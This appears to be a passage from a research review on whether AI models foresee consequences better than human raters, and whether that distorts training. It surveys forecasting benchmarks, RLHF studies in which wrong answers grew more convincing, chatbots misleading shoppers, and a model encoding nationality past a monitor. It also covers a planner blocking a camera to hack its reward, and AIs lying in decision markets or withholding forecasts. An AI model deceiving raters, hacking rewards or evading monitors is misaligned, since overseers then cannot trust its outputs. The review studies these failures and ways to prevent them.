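More capable models had better effect scores. The rank correlation with general capability was +0.76 in the main setting, +0.75 when the models saw only what one civilization could see, and +0.58 in worlds with different rules and maps. The stronger models also predicted smaller changes, which may explain their scores without any better foresight, because a model that predicts changes that are too large can raise its score just by predicting smaller ones. Doing so doesn't improve its guesses about direction, and the correlation between capability and accuracy about direction was only +0.34 to +0.39, which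 could easily be chance with eleven models.

Skill at ordinary forecasting didn't reliably carry over to predicting the effects of edits either. GLM-5.3 was the best of the eleven models at forecasting quantities in unedited games, but it was near the bottom at predicting whether an edit would raise or lower them.

Li and colleagues also tested an "expert", which is GPT-5.6 Sol with a manual and some tools. It scored +0.13, compared with −0.60 for Sol by itself, and got the direction right 76% of the time. (This can exceed 71% because the measure ignores cases where the forecaster predicts no change.) The manual explains the game's rules and lists regularities from 447 other worlds. The expert could also take notes, run calculations and work out its forecasts for the edited and unedited games together, which probably removed much of the inconsistency.

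A rater who gave Sol the same manual and tools would predict the effects of edits better than Opus 5 does without them, even though Opus 5 is more capable. For a pricing rule, the closest equivalent to the manual would be a good record of past price changes and what followed. Whichever side has that record may have the advantage, almost regardless of whose model is newer.

Not every model benefits from extra tools. When Li and colleagues had Sol write a small simulation of the game before answering, its effect score rose from −0.53 to −0.24 on a sample of 30 decision points. Four other models did worse when they wrote simulations. One of them, Kimi K3, ranks above Sol in general capability.

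Lee and colleagues got a more favorable result from a smaller trial with ForecastBench-Sim. They made two edits to the game, switching a civilization's government to a republic and giving it 500 gold. They then collected each model's forecasts with and without information about the edit, and scored both against what happened in the edited game. The information improved the average score of each of the nine models, by 0.013 to 0.062 on a scale from 0 to 1.

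A separate check with Claude Opus 4.5 is harder to interpret. Adding a condition with no real content to the question left the model's Brier score almost unchanged, at 0.165 compared with 0.169. Switching to a republic raised the score to 0.360, which is worse than always answering 50%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model was responding to the edit and not just to the word "if". The model may have misjudged what a republic would do, or the edited games may have been harder to predict. Lee and colleagues describe these trials as demonstrations, and two edits are too few to compare with the eleven in CivWorldBench.

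### Useful advice from poor forecasters

An AI might give good advice without predicting effects accurately. Li and colleagues had an agent built on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a mid-ranking model, play one civilization for 150 turns in each of 76 worlds. It averaged 157.5 points alone, 164.0 with forecasts and advice from a second copy of the same model, and 160.8 with advice from Kimi K3. Neither gain is statistically significant, and the 95% confidence interval for the larger one runs from −4.2 to 17.3 points.

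In a shorter test, the agent revised a plan either by itself or with advice, then carried out each version four times for 20 turns. Over 36 worlds, plans revised with Sol's advice scored 1.4 points higher than the agent's own revisions. Plans revised with Opus 5's advice scored 1.3 points higher, those with Flash-Next's 0.2 higher, and those with Kimi K3's 0.7 lower. None of these four differences is clearly distinguishable from zero, but Opus 5's advice beat Kimi K3's by a statistically significant 1.9 points, although Kimi K3 had been slightly better at plain forecasting.

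Trying plans out worked better than forecasting how they would do. Li and colleagues picked whichever plan had scored best in two of its runs, then checked its score in the other two. Including the advised plans among the choices added 2.4 points (interval 0.8 to 4.2). Picking plans by the AIs' forecasts instead produced no clear gain. The advisers could help produce a better plan but couldn't reliably tell which plan was better. If that holds for pricing rules, it strengthens the case for trying a rule for a month first.

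In one game, Opus 5's advice helped even though its forecast was wrong. The agent had given up two cities because a calculator put the chance of losing them at 100%. Opus 5 pointed out that this was the chance of losing them *if* someone attacked. The agent then defended one of the cities and ended with two more cities on average than under its first plan. Opus 5 had predicted that the first plan would score about 155 points, but it scored between 83 and 111 in four runs. In another game, Sol estimated only a 7% chance of losing any city but recommended higher taxes and more defences, which lowered the agent's score by 8 points. Li and colleagues chose both games after seeing the results, so the games illustrate possible outcomes but don't show how common they are.

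### Results of real experiments

Outside games, the best test of whether an AI can predict the effects of actions is to have it predict the results of experiments. When researchers give a treatment to one randomly chosen group and compare it with another group, they directly estimate the treatment's effect. The main danger is leakage, since the AI may have read the results in training.

In *AI Forecasting*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 effects. They had GPT-4 simulate how people would respond to each version of a survey, and used the difference in simulated responses between versions as its prediction of the effect. The predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects and were at least as accurate as human forecasters'. Accuracy stayed high for unpublished studies, so GPT-4 wasn't simply remembering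 results.

In *Can large language models help predict results*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) compared predictions for a single large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with the actual results, close to the 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 human experts. The correlation for GPT-3.5, one model generation older, was only 0.07. In neuroscience, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) found that language models predicted results better than human experts did (*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*).

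AI has also predicted the results of AI research better than human experts. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could predict which of two research ideas did better on a set of benchmarks. The test used 1,585 pairs of ideas that became public after the model's training data ended. A version of GPT-4.1, trained on 6,000 other pairs and given a tool for finding related papers, chose correctly 64.4% of the time on pairs about language processing, far more often than the human experts. The researchers recruited 25 experts in all. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the model was still wrong on about 36% of the language processing pairs.

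Specialised training can matter more than size. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025), Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained a small model on 2.9 million individual responses from past experiments. On studies it hadn't seen, the model matched the spread of people's answers 13% better than the much more capable GPT-4o. But matching the spread of answers is a different skill from predicting effects (*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, 2026). A model could perfectly imitate suppliers' survey answers under the present commission and still wrongly predict how a higher commission would change them.

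### Do newer models predict experiments better?

The most careful recent study is *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026). Six models forecast the size of each effect from the plans that economists had registered before running their studies, nearly all of which were randomised experiments. For example, the models forecast how a set of pricing schemes would change the chance that a shop visitor buys something.

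Vivalt tried to ensure that the models had not already seen the results they were forecasting. The models had no web access, and each model forecast results only from papers that first appeared after its training data ended. Vivalt also searched for earlier mentions in talks, abstracts and news stories, and asked the models whether they remembered any results. They recognised some from papers that Vivalt had already excluded, but none from the remaining papers. The models still did better than a simple benchmark after Vivalt dropped the papers that a model had forecast most accurately, up to about half of the total.

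The table gives mean squared errors for 862 questions from the 21 papers that every model could fairly forecast. Effects are in standard deviations of the outcome.

| Forecaster | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Always predict no effect | 0.0400 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0235 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0233 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0226 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0226 |
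| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 |

All six models beat the forecast of no effect, which none of the eleven models did in the main CivWorldBench setting. GPT-6 Astra's squared error was 47% lower than that forecast's, or 62% lower after Vivalt subtracted the error due to the experiments' limited samples. The models' stated uncertainty also matched the results fairly well. For all but GPT-5.1, 75% to 83% of results fell inside the range that should contain 80% of them.

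More capable models tended to predict better, but most of the improvement was from GPT-5.1 to the other five models. Those five scored too closely to tell apart with 21 papers. They may be near the limit of what can be predicted from a registered plan, or they may all lack the same knowledge. Vivalt found that forecasts tended to be more accurate when plans were longer, so some of the remaining error may come from details missing from the plans.

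Models differ more in how well they predict the results of machine learning experiments. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had AIs propose 288 changes to programs for eight prediction tasks. They ran the changed programs and kept the 269 changes that gave usable results. Five models then predicted how each change would affect the program's score.

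| Model | R² | Right direction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% |

Under a simple statistical model, picking the idea that an AI ranks highest achieves a fraction √R² of the gain from the best idea, which is 70% for Opus 5.5 and 36% for Kimi K3. More time to reason helped the three strongest models (Opus 5.5's R² rose from 0.35 to 0.49) but not the other two. The tasks come from old public competitions, so the models may have read about what worked in them, though not the results of these particular changes.

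The AIs that proposed the changes also differed in how often their changes had the intended effect. When Bansal and colleagues asked for ideas that would improve the score, Fable 5.1's ideas improved it 88% of the time, GPT-6 Astra's 62% and Kimi K3's 52%.

The models tested by Bansal and colleagues somewhat exaggerate the effects of changes, by the measure that matters to someone relying on their forecasts. When a model predicts a change of 1 unit, the actual change averages about 0.8 units for Opus 5.5 and 0.6 to 0.7 for the others, calculated by dividing R² by the slope of the fitted line. Bansal and colleagues conclude instead that every model underestimates large changes, since, for example, Opus 5.5 typically predicted about 1.2 units when a change improved the score by 2. But any sensible forecaster would show this pattern, because the largest changes are partly due to things that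 nobody could foresee. The newest models in Vivalt's study also exaggerate somewhat, as a forecast larger by 1 goes with a result larger by about 0.9. A rater could correct for a steady exaggeration by shrinking every forecast, but Li and colleagues found that no single correction would work for their models, which erred in both directions.

Neither Vivalt nor Bansal and colleagues compared the models with people. All the comparisons with experts used GPT-4, GPT-4.1 or models of a similar age, and these models already matched or beat the experts. Newer models probably have a larger advantage over an unaided rater in predicting the results of experiments like these, but nobody has measured it.

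The pricing rule only partly resembles these experiments. If the marketplace raised the commission for a random half of its suppliers and counted departures after a month, an AI that had read thousands of economics papers would probably predict the result better than most raters. Applying the rule to everyone for two years is closer to an edit in Freeciv, because suppliers and competitors would have time to react to one another.

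## Does a rater's poorer foresight distort training?

A rater's poorer foresight is a problem for training only if it changes what the AI learns, which could happen in two ways. In *exploited foresight*, the AI predicts an effect that the rater will miss and acts on that prediction. For example, it might propose the pricing rule because it expects the rater to notice the extra revenue but not think of the suppliers. In *blind selection*, training reinforces whatever the rater overrates, and the AI doesn't have to predict anything. Several experiments have produced distortions, and blind selection is enough to explain nearly all of them. The only clear case of exploited foresight comes from a small computer game.

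### Wrong answers that became more convincing

In an early and much-cited experiment, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval makes an AI's mistakes harder to spot. They trained language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, using rewards that imitated human approval. A reward model trained on people's judgements scored the story answers. Programs earned rewards by passing the two simplest tests, because people who check programs tend to write simple tests. Then 45 people judged the results, with three minutes for each story question and ten for each program.

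Training raised people's approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. People also approved more of the wrong answers:

| Task | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
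| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often.

A later re-examination of the code, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the story experiments. The training program cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained the information needed to answer. The reward model did not receive the stories. The AI could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and training could reward little except answers that sounded right. Wen and colleagues replied that real raters also have limited information.

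The researchers who found the faults repeated one of the two story experiments with a newer model, and gave the full stories to both that model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, whose training problems had been cut short in about a third of cases.

The faults make the story result a poor guide to ordinary training, but they help to identify the cause. An AI that hasn't seen the relevant part of a story can't exploit knowledge that its answer is wrong, so its wrong answers became more convincing through blind selection. The corrected experiment suggests that a rater's weaknesses do less damage when the AI can do the task well and the rater can usually tell when it has. If the marketplace's rater recognises most good pricing rules, proposing good rules may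 be the easiest way to score well.

### Rating before and after the consequences

Liang and colleagues studied a case where the rater has to guess what will happen next, unlike a story answer, which is already right or wrong when someone judges it. A chatbot advises a shopper who must choose among three products or buy nothing, and who needs a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television. The chatbot sees a table of the products' features, but the shopper can learn about them only by asking.

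A large language model played the shopper and compared the service of two such chatbots. In ordinary training, it gave its preference right after the conversation and its decision about what to buy. In *hindsight simulation*, it was first told whether the product it had bought met the requirement. Real benefit was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. The benefit of buying a suitable product was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

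Training on immediate ratings raised one chatbot's average satisfaction score to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the real benefit fell to −0.71, meaning shoppers would have done better to buy nothing. Training with hindsight simulation produced a lower satisfaction score, 0.41, but a real benefit of 0.18.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use chatbots trained in the two ways. They rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy, and again after the buyers learned whether their purchase was suitable.

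| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

This is good evidence that a rater's poor foresight can distort training, because both chatbots had the same information and only the timing of the ratings differed. It is much weaker evidence that an AI's advantage in foresight grows with its capability. The model that played the shopper had ten times as many parameters as the smaller chatbots and was still misled, because it couldn't see the table. The chatbots' advantage came from access to facts, which a weak AI can also have.

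The experiment also does not establish that the chatbots foresaw the shoppers' disappointment. The chatbots had the facts they needed to predict it. But if shoppers prefer a chatbot that says a product has the feature they want, training will reinforce that claim whether or not the chatbot predicts that it will lead to a bad purchase.

Hindsight can also leave out the consequences of options nobody chose. In one example, a chatbot trained with hindsight told a shopper that a $950 dishwasher was the only suitable one, although a $770 one also met the requirement. After buying the $950 dishwasher, the shopper learned that it was suitable, but not that the cheaper one was too. Likewise, the marketplace's rater could see most suppliers stay in a simulation without learning that another rule would have kept more of them.

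### When an imperfect simulator helps

Even an inaccurate simulator removes the reward for misleading the rater, as long as its forecast doesn't depend on what the AI says about its proposal. Suppose the suppliers are 95% likely to leave, but a simulator puts the chance at 70%, however persuasive the proposal is. If the rule would bring in $1 million and losing the suppliers would cost $1.5 million, the rater expects a loss of $50,000 and rejects the rule. Without the simulator, the AI might persuade the rater that the chance is only 20%, and the rater would then expect a gain of $700,000 and approve the rule.

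The simulator can even be a copy of the AI. When Liang and colleagues simulated outcomes with the chatbot's underlying model, the real benefit was 0.12, nearly as good as the 0.18 with the much larger model. They suggest leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt, so that the chatbot's claims can't influence the simulated outcome.

This protection disappears if the pricing AI runs the simulation as part of its proposal, or if developers train the simulator on the ratings that follow. Training would then reward optimistic simulations just as it rewards optimistic explanations.

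Even an independent simulator can mislead the rater when the AI chooses actions whose effects the simulator mispredicts. If the simulator always underestimates how many suppliers a higher commission drives away, training will favour high commissions even if the AI does nothing to persuade the rater.

The simulation also has to run long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that if later effects count for less, the largest possible error from stopping early shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. At a discount of 1% a month, however, effects more than two years away could make up 78% of the total. A simulation of the first quarter would miss the suppliers' departure.

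### Rewarding a step for where it seems to lead

MONA, short for *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*, takes nearly the opposite approach. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action at step i to maximise the sum of the present and later rewards,

rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T,

where T is the last step. MONA maximises only rᵢ + Aᵢ, where Aᵢ is the overseer's forecast of the action's later benefits. If a step pays off later in a way that the overseer didn't expect, the payoff doesn't reinforce it.

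Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an AI earns a high reward through several actions that together do something its designers didn't want. They compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. In the two with language models, both methods gave the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also reinforced the first.

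In one setting, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. An overseer checked whether the tests were correct but not whether they were thorough. With ordinary training, the model wrote easy tests, and its programs passed them but did badly on separate, better tests. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but higher on the better ones.

In the other, a model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers had made up the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to make nearly perfect decisions, although a monitor found almost no mention of nationality in the summaries. Changing only the nationality in the applications made its decisions much worse, so the summaries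 must have conveyed it indirectly. The model trained with MONA did about as well as a model could without using nationality.

In both settings, the overseer failed to foresee how the model would use its first step, but the model didn't need to foresee it either. Ordinary training plays out both steps and reinforces the first if the second goes well, so the AI learns to act as if it had foreseen the result. An accident in the loan experiment supports this reading. In one run, the researchers mistakenly reversed the monitor's reward so that it favoured mentioning nationality, but the model still conveyed nationality only indirectly, so it was probably not hiding it to get past the monitor. Farquhar and colleagues think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality.

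The third setting does involve foresight. In a game on a small grid, the player is meant to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it detects this. The player can instead block the camera with one box and then push both in for extra reward. The researchers used a planning method that works out the consequences of each move up to a chosen horizon. It did the task as intended with a short horizon but blocked the camera with a long one, because it had calculated that this would bring more reward later.

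This is exploited foresight, and it became more likely as the planner looked further ahead. But the planner knew the game's rules exactly, and it fooled a camera rather than a rater who was trying to predict the effects of its moves. No experiment of this kind has yet improved an AI's forecasts of real consequences while holding its rater's foresight fixed.

### Whether ratings should depend on outcomes

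Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval in the loan task on results. A copy of a model, no longer changed by training, made a decision from each summary, and the overseer approved summaries that led to good decisions. Nationality again influenced the decisions. Farquhar and colleagues take this as a warning about Liang and colleagues' method. They would rather keep ratings based on foresight and use other kinds of oversight to catch bad single actions. MONA itself does not address such actions, such as misleading a shopper within one conversation.

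The two groups' results are compatible because the outcomes they showed raters differ in how well they measure what people want. Whether a television has 8K resolution is a good measure of whether the shopper got what they asked for, but the share of correct loan decisions isn't a good measure of what a lender wants if the lender also wants the model to ignore nationality.

For the pricing rule, showing the rater a simulated count of the suppliers who remain after two years would be useful. It would become dangerous if the AI could raise the count without keeping more suppliers, for instance by changing which accounts are classed as active.

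### What it costs to stay within the rater's foresight

MONA's performance depends on how well the overseer predicts. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval reflects how well an expert would do from each point onwards, the AI does at least as well as the expert. If approval reflects the best possible continuation, the AI finds the best strategy. When the overseer is less far-sighted, the AI misses some good strategies.

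This cost grows with the AI's foresight advantage. Take the earlier example of 1,000 pricing rules whose true values vary as widely as the rater's errors, with a standard deviation of $100,000 for both. The rater's favourite is worth about $229,000 more than the average rule, but an AI with smaller errors could choose a better one:

| Standard deviation of the AI's errors | Value of the AI's choice above average | Cost of using the rater's choice |
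|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $229,000 | $0 |
| $50,000 | $290,000 | $61,000 |
| $0 | $324,000 | $95,000 |

The harm stops growing once the AI's forecasts are perfect. The comparison assumes that the AI would use its better forecasts to benefit the marketplace, but ordinary training may not teach it to do so.

An overseer doesn't need perfect foresight for MONA to work. When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the overseer's estimates in the grid game, a somewhat longer horizon still produced good play without cheating. Heath (2026) had less success in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, a follow-up in which the overseer had to learn what to approve. In the original results Heath cites, a neural network playing the game cheated 91.5% of the time after ordinary training and never after MONA with a perfect overseer. With the best learned overseer, it never cheated either, but it did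 the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with the perfect overseer. Heath trained it for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original runs, so more training might have improved its play or led it to cheat.

A rater with an AI helper could approve more good rules, which would reduce the loss from the rater's poorer foresight. But Farquhar and colleagues warn that a better predictor can reintroduce the problem. In the loan task, traders in a prediction market might notice that the summaries convey nationality and correctly predict a high score, without telling the overseer why. The marketplace's rater should therefore ask the helper what will happen to the suppliers rather than how well the rule will score.

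## Tests that would separate the positions

The best-known comparisons of AIs with people use short-range questions and people without AI help. The four positions hardly disagree about that case, but they differ over long horizons and AI-assisted raters. Each table entry gives the expected change in the foresight advantage as AIs become more capable.

| Position | Rater alone, weeks ahead | Rater alone, years ahead | Assisted rater, weeks ahead | Assisted rater, years ahead |
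|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger AIs foresee what raters can't | Grows until the AI nears the ceiling | Grows | Grows, perhaps slowly | Grows |
| Unpredictability limits everyone | Grows until the AI nears the ceiling | Stays near zero | No clear prediction | Stays near zero |
| Checking is easier than predicting | Can grow | Can grow | Stays small if the rater sees the AI's reasons | Stays small if the rater can check the reasons without waiting |
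| Raters can use AI too | Can grow | Can grow | Stays small if the helper keeps up | Stays small if the helper keeps up |

A growing AI lead over unaided people on short-term questions would be consistent with every position. If AIs pulled ahead of Metaculus's professional forecasters, that would refute only the claim that trained people are already near the limit of what can be predicted.

More than one position may be right, for different questions. For example, events ten years away could be too unpredictable for anyone to forecast, while a good helper could close the gap in forecasting events one year away.

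### Outcomes that nobody observes

If the marketplace adopts only the rules its rater likes, nobody finds out whether the AI was right about the others. Missing outcomes can also reward lying. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) describes a manager choosing between two developers, A and B. Experts earn money by improving on the current forecasts, which give A a 60% chance of finishing on time and B an 80% chance. One expert believes the right figures are 70% and 80%. If the expert says so, the manager hires B, and the expert earns nothing because the forecast for B was already right. If the expert claims that B's chance is below 70%, the manager hires A and pays the expert for the better forecast of A, and nobody tests the lie about B. An AI trained to forecast accurately could learn to lie in the same way.

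Their remedy is to choose the action partly at random and divide each score by the probability of the action taken. Suppose the marketplace adopts the rule with probability d, and the forecast for it would earn a score s. The weighted score is s/d with probability d and zero otherwise, so it averages d × s/d = s, the same as if the marketplace always saw the outcome. If an action is chosen 10% of the time, its score is multiplied by ten when it is taken. Wang and Pfeiffer point out in *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) that forecasters don't need to know the probabilities, as long as they trust that every action has some chance of being chosen. Chen and colleagues prove that if some action has no chance of being chosen, no scoring scheme can make honesty the uniquely best policy.

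The weighting adds a lot of noise. A forecaster who says 50% has a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens. If the marketplace adopts the rule one time in ten, the weighted score is 2.5 (0.25 divided by 0.1) when the rule is adopted and zero otherwise, so its standard deviation is 0.75. Measuring the advantage on such rules takes at least ten times as many decisions as it would if the marketplace always adopted them.

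The marketplace also has to adopt some rules that it expects to lose money. If a rule would lose $425,000 on average, adopting it 10% of the time costs an average of $42,500 per decision. Lowering the chance to 1% would cut that to $4,250, but each score would then be multiplied by 100. Even a 1% chance is far too high for an action that could do enormous damage, so the remedy is hardest to use in the cases where a foresight advantage would be most dangerous.

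If the aim is just to measure the AI's advantage, the marketplace needs to randomise only the rules for which the AI and the rater give different probabilities. When their probabilities match, they get the same score whatever happens.

Some methods avoid random choices altogether. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes scoring forecasts of an observable proxy for each action's consequences. The marketplace could ask suppliers whether they would leave if the commission rose, and score the AI on how well it predicted their answers. But an AI could predict the answers perfectly and still be wrong about who leaves. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows that a decision maker can instead reward a single expert for an honest recommendation. This might lead to a good decision, but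 it yields no forecasts of the alternatives to compare with the rater's.

### Slow outcomes, unknown ceilings and withheld forecasts

Two-year forecasts by today's AIs won't resolve until December 2028, when the models will be long out of date. Researchers can test an AI on old records instead, but it may have read about the outcomes in training.

The limit on predictive accuracy is unknown for real-world events because each happens only once, but trials allow a partial estimate. After Vivalt corrected for the trials' limited samples, GPT-6 Astra had a mean squared error of 0.0145. Nobody knows how much of that error a better forecaster could remove.

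An AI may also foresee more than it reports, which would make its measured advantage smaller than its real one. To test for this, developers could train one copy of a model only to forecast accurately and another to win approval, then ask both what the same rules would do. If the first copy predicts that suppliers will leave and the second doesn't, the second may be withholding that prediction. But training for approval may instead have made it worse at forecasting, so the comparison can't prove concealment.

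### An experiment in a world that can be rerun

A simulated world removes most of these obstacles. Lee and colleagues and Li and colleagues have already used Freeciv to score models' forecasts of what an edit would change, but neither study compared raters with different kinds of help. A decisive experiment could go like this:

1. Researchers save 100 games. Agents at five levels of capability each propose an action in every game and forecast what will happen with and without it, 10, 30, 90 and 210 turns ahead.
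2. Experienced players act as raters. By random assignment, a rater works alone, sees the agent's forecast and reasons, has an AI helper one generation older than the agent, or has a helper as capable as the agent. The rater makes the same forecasts, then approves or rejects the action.
3. The computer plays on from each saved game 100 times without any action and 100 times with each agent's action, using new random seeds.

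This requires 2,000 ratings, which would take 500 hours at 15 minutes each, and 60,000 runs of the game, about eight times as many as Li and colleagues collected. The raters have to know the game, because an agent's lead over beginners would mean little. In Lee and colleagues' pilot with ten beginners, the group's average forecast was about as good as spreading the probability evenly.

If an event happens in 62 of 100 runs, its probability is about 0.62. Lee and colleagues suggest scoring forecasts against frequencies like this instead of against a single outcome. The foresight advantage, (p − r)² − (p − a)², equals r² − a² + 2p(a − r), which is linear in p, so random errors in the estimate of p average out. The estimate of the agent's distance from the ceiling, (p − a)², is too large on average, but by at most 0.0025 with 100 runs.

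Even a perfect forecaster with only the players' information would usually fall short of this ceiling, because a saved game also contains facts hidden from the players, such as how aggressive each opponent is. Researchers could give a few forecasters the full saved game to find out how much the hidden facts matter.

### What the results would mean

The strongest evidence for a growing advantage would come if more capable agents had a larger lead over raters, even when the raters had helpers as capable as the agents, especially at 210 turns. Raters could not expect better help than that in practice.

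Unpredictability would be the best explanation if all the forecasts for 210 turns ahead, from the weakest agent's to the strongest's, were close to the frequencies in the reruns. Equal scores alone wouldn't be enough, because agents and raters could all be making the same error. If they all said 50% and the event happened in 90 runs out of 100, a better AI could still forecast more accurately than the raters.

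If checking a forecast is easier than making one, raters who see the agent's reasons should stay close to the agent without a helper. But they could also do this by copying the agent's number. Researchers should therefore sometimes alter a forecast or delete an important fact from the explanation. Raters who check would often notice these changes, unlike those who copy.

The older helper matters most for testing the view that raters can use AI too. If the gap stays small at all five levels of capability when raters use a helper one generation behind, they can keep up. If it stays small only when the helper is equally capable, raters can keep up only while they have the newest models.

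A second stage could test whether agents exploit the gap. Researchers could train two copies of an agent on the approvals of the same unaided raters, and give only one copy the manual that helped GPT-5.6 Sol predict the effects of edits. The manual could improve that copy's foresight without changing the underlying model. If a larger share of that copy's approved actions did harm that the raters hadn't foreseen, its better foresight would be the likely cause.

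### Why a result in a game may not transfer

Lee and colleagues warn that Freeciv has fixed rules and opponents that follow programmed routines. Suppliers, by contrast, can learn, talk to one another and change their minds about the marketplace. Li and colleagues had to modify the game because several character traits had little effect on the opponents' behavior and wars rarely ended.

The game's predictability after 210 turns depends on design choices like these, so it is weak evidence of how predictable a marketplace is after two years. The experiment therefore can't show how much unpredictability limits real decisions. Its results on how people use helpers are more likely to apply outside the game.

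There is some evidence that models with more skill in the game are also better at forecasting real events. Models' overall scores on CivWorldBench correlated at 0.79 to 0.95 with their scores on real-world forecasting leaderboards, but each comparison included only four to six models, and the overall score covers much more than predicting effects. Alexander thinks the difference in difficulty between plain and causal forecasts might be similar in the game and in the world, even though the world is harder to forecast.

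### Trials that AIs and raters forecast in advance

In a randomised trial, researchers see what happens under both options, so they don't need to weight any scores. Vivalt's study comes close to the test the debate needs, but it has no raters. A fuller version would randomly assign raters to the same four kinds of help and collect their forecasts before the trial began. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) is a partial model. Developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI before researchers randomly assigned the task to one of those conditions. Outside experts also forecast the overall result, for up to $50 each, minus an amount that grew with the square of their error.

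The organisers should also get a commitment to report every outcome in the test. AIs drafted 14,103 questions from the plans in Vivalt's study, but only 5,307 matched a result in the finished papers.

The Agency Fund intends to release the plans of unfinished social science trials in December 2026 for its *Prediction Tournament*, a contest with $500,000 in prizes. Forecasts are due in March 2027, and the organisers expect to name the winners in January 2028. Anyone can enter with any method, so AIs working alone may compete with people who use AI. But a method might win because better forecasters chose it. Randomly assigning forecasters to work with or without AI would avoid this problem.

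The Forecasting Research Institute is working on a new test of conditional forecasts. Alexander said in November that it would produce results in a few months. The institute is also using Freeciv to study causal forecasts. Ming is preparing a larger trial of people who forecast with AI. If the trial uses market questions again, it will test how well participants use the AI's help, but not whether they foresee the effects of actions.

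Machine learning research offers quicker results. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had AIs and human experts decide which experiments to run on eight research problems, while the same AI coder carried out everyone's instructions. Each attempt lasted at most five days. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The test measures skill at interpreting results as well as foresight. The 24 experts weren't allowed AI help in designing experiments, so it would be useful to add a group of experts who were.

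### Audits of approved actions

Few trials last long enough to reveal harms that take years to appear, but companies can review actions they approved earlier. When the marketplace's rater approves a rule, the company could seal two sets of forecasts, one from the rater and one from a copy of the pricing AI trained only for accuracy. Two years later, auditors would compare both with what happened to the suppliers. If neither set predicted the harm, the rater and the AI had the same blind spot. If only the AI's forecasts predicted it, the rater approved the rule because of poorer foresight, and the auditors could check whether the AI's proposal had omitted the harm.

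Auditors should expect some of the rules an honest AI picks to do worse than it predicted, because the highest-rated option among many tends to be overrated. The company may also give newer AIs harder problems. To control for these effects, it could assign each pricing problem at random to an older or a newer AI and have both AIs consider the same number of rules.

Auditors would need to examine about 1,050 approvals for each AI to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in harmful approvals from 5% to 8%. Few marketplaces adopt that many pricing rules, so companies would probably have to pool their records. The audit would also miss good rules that raters had rejected, unless the companies adopted a few rejected rules at random.
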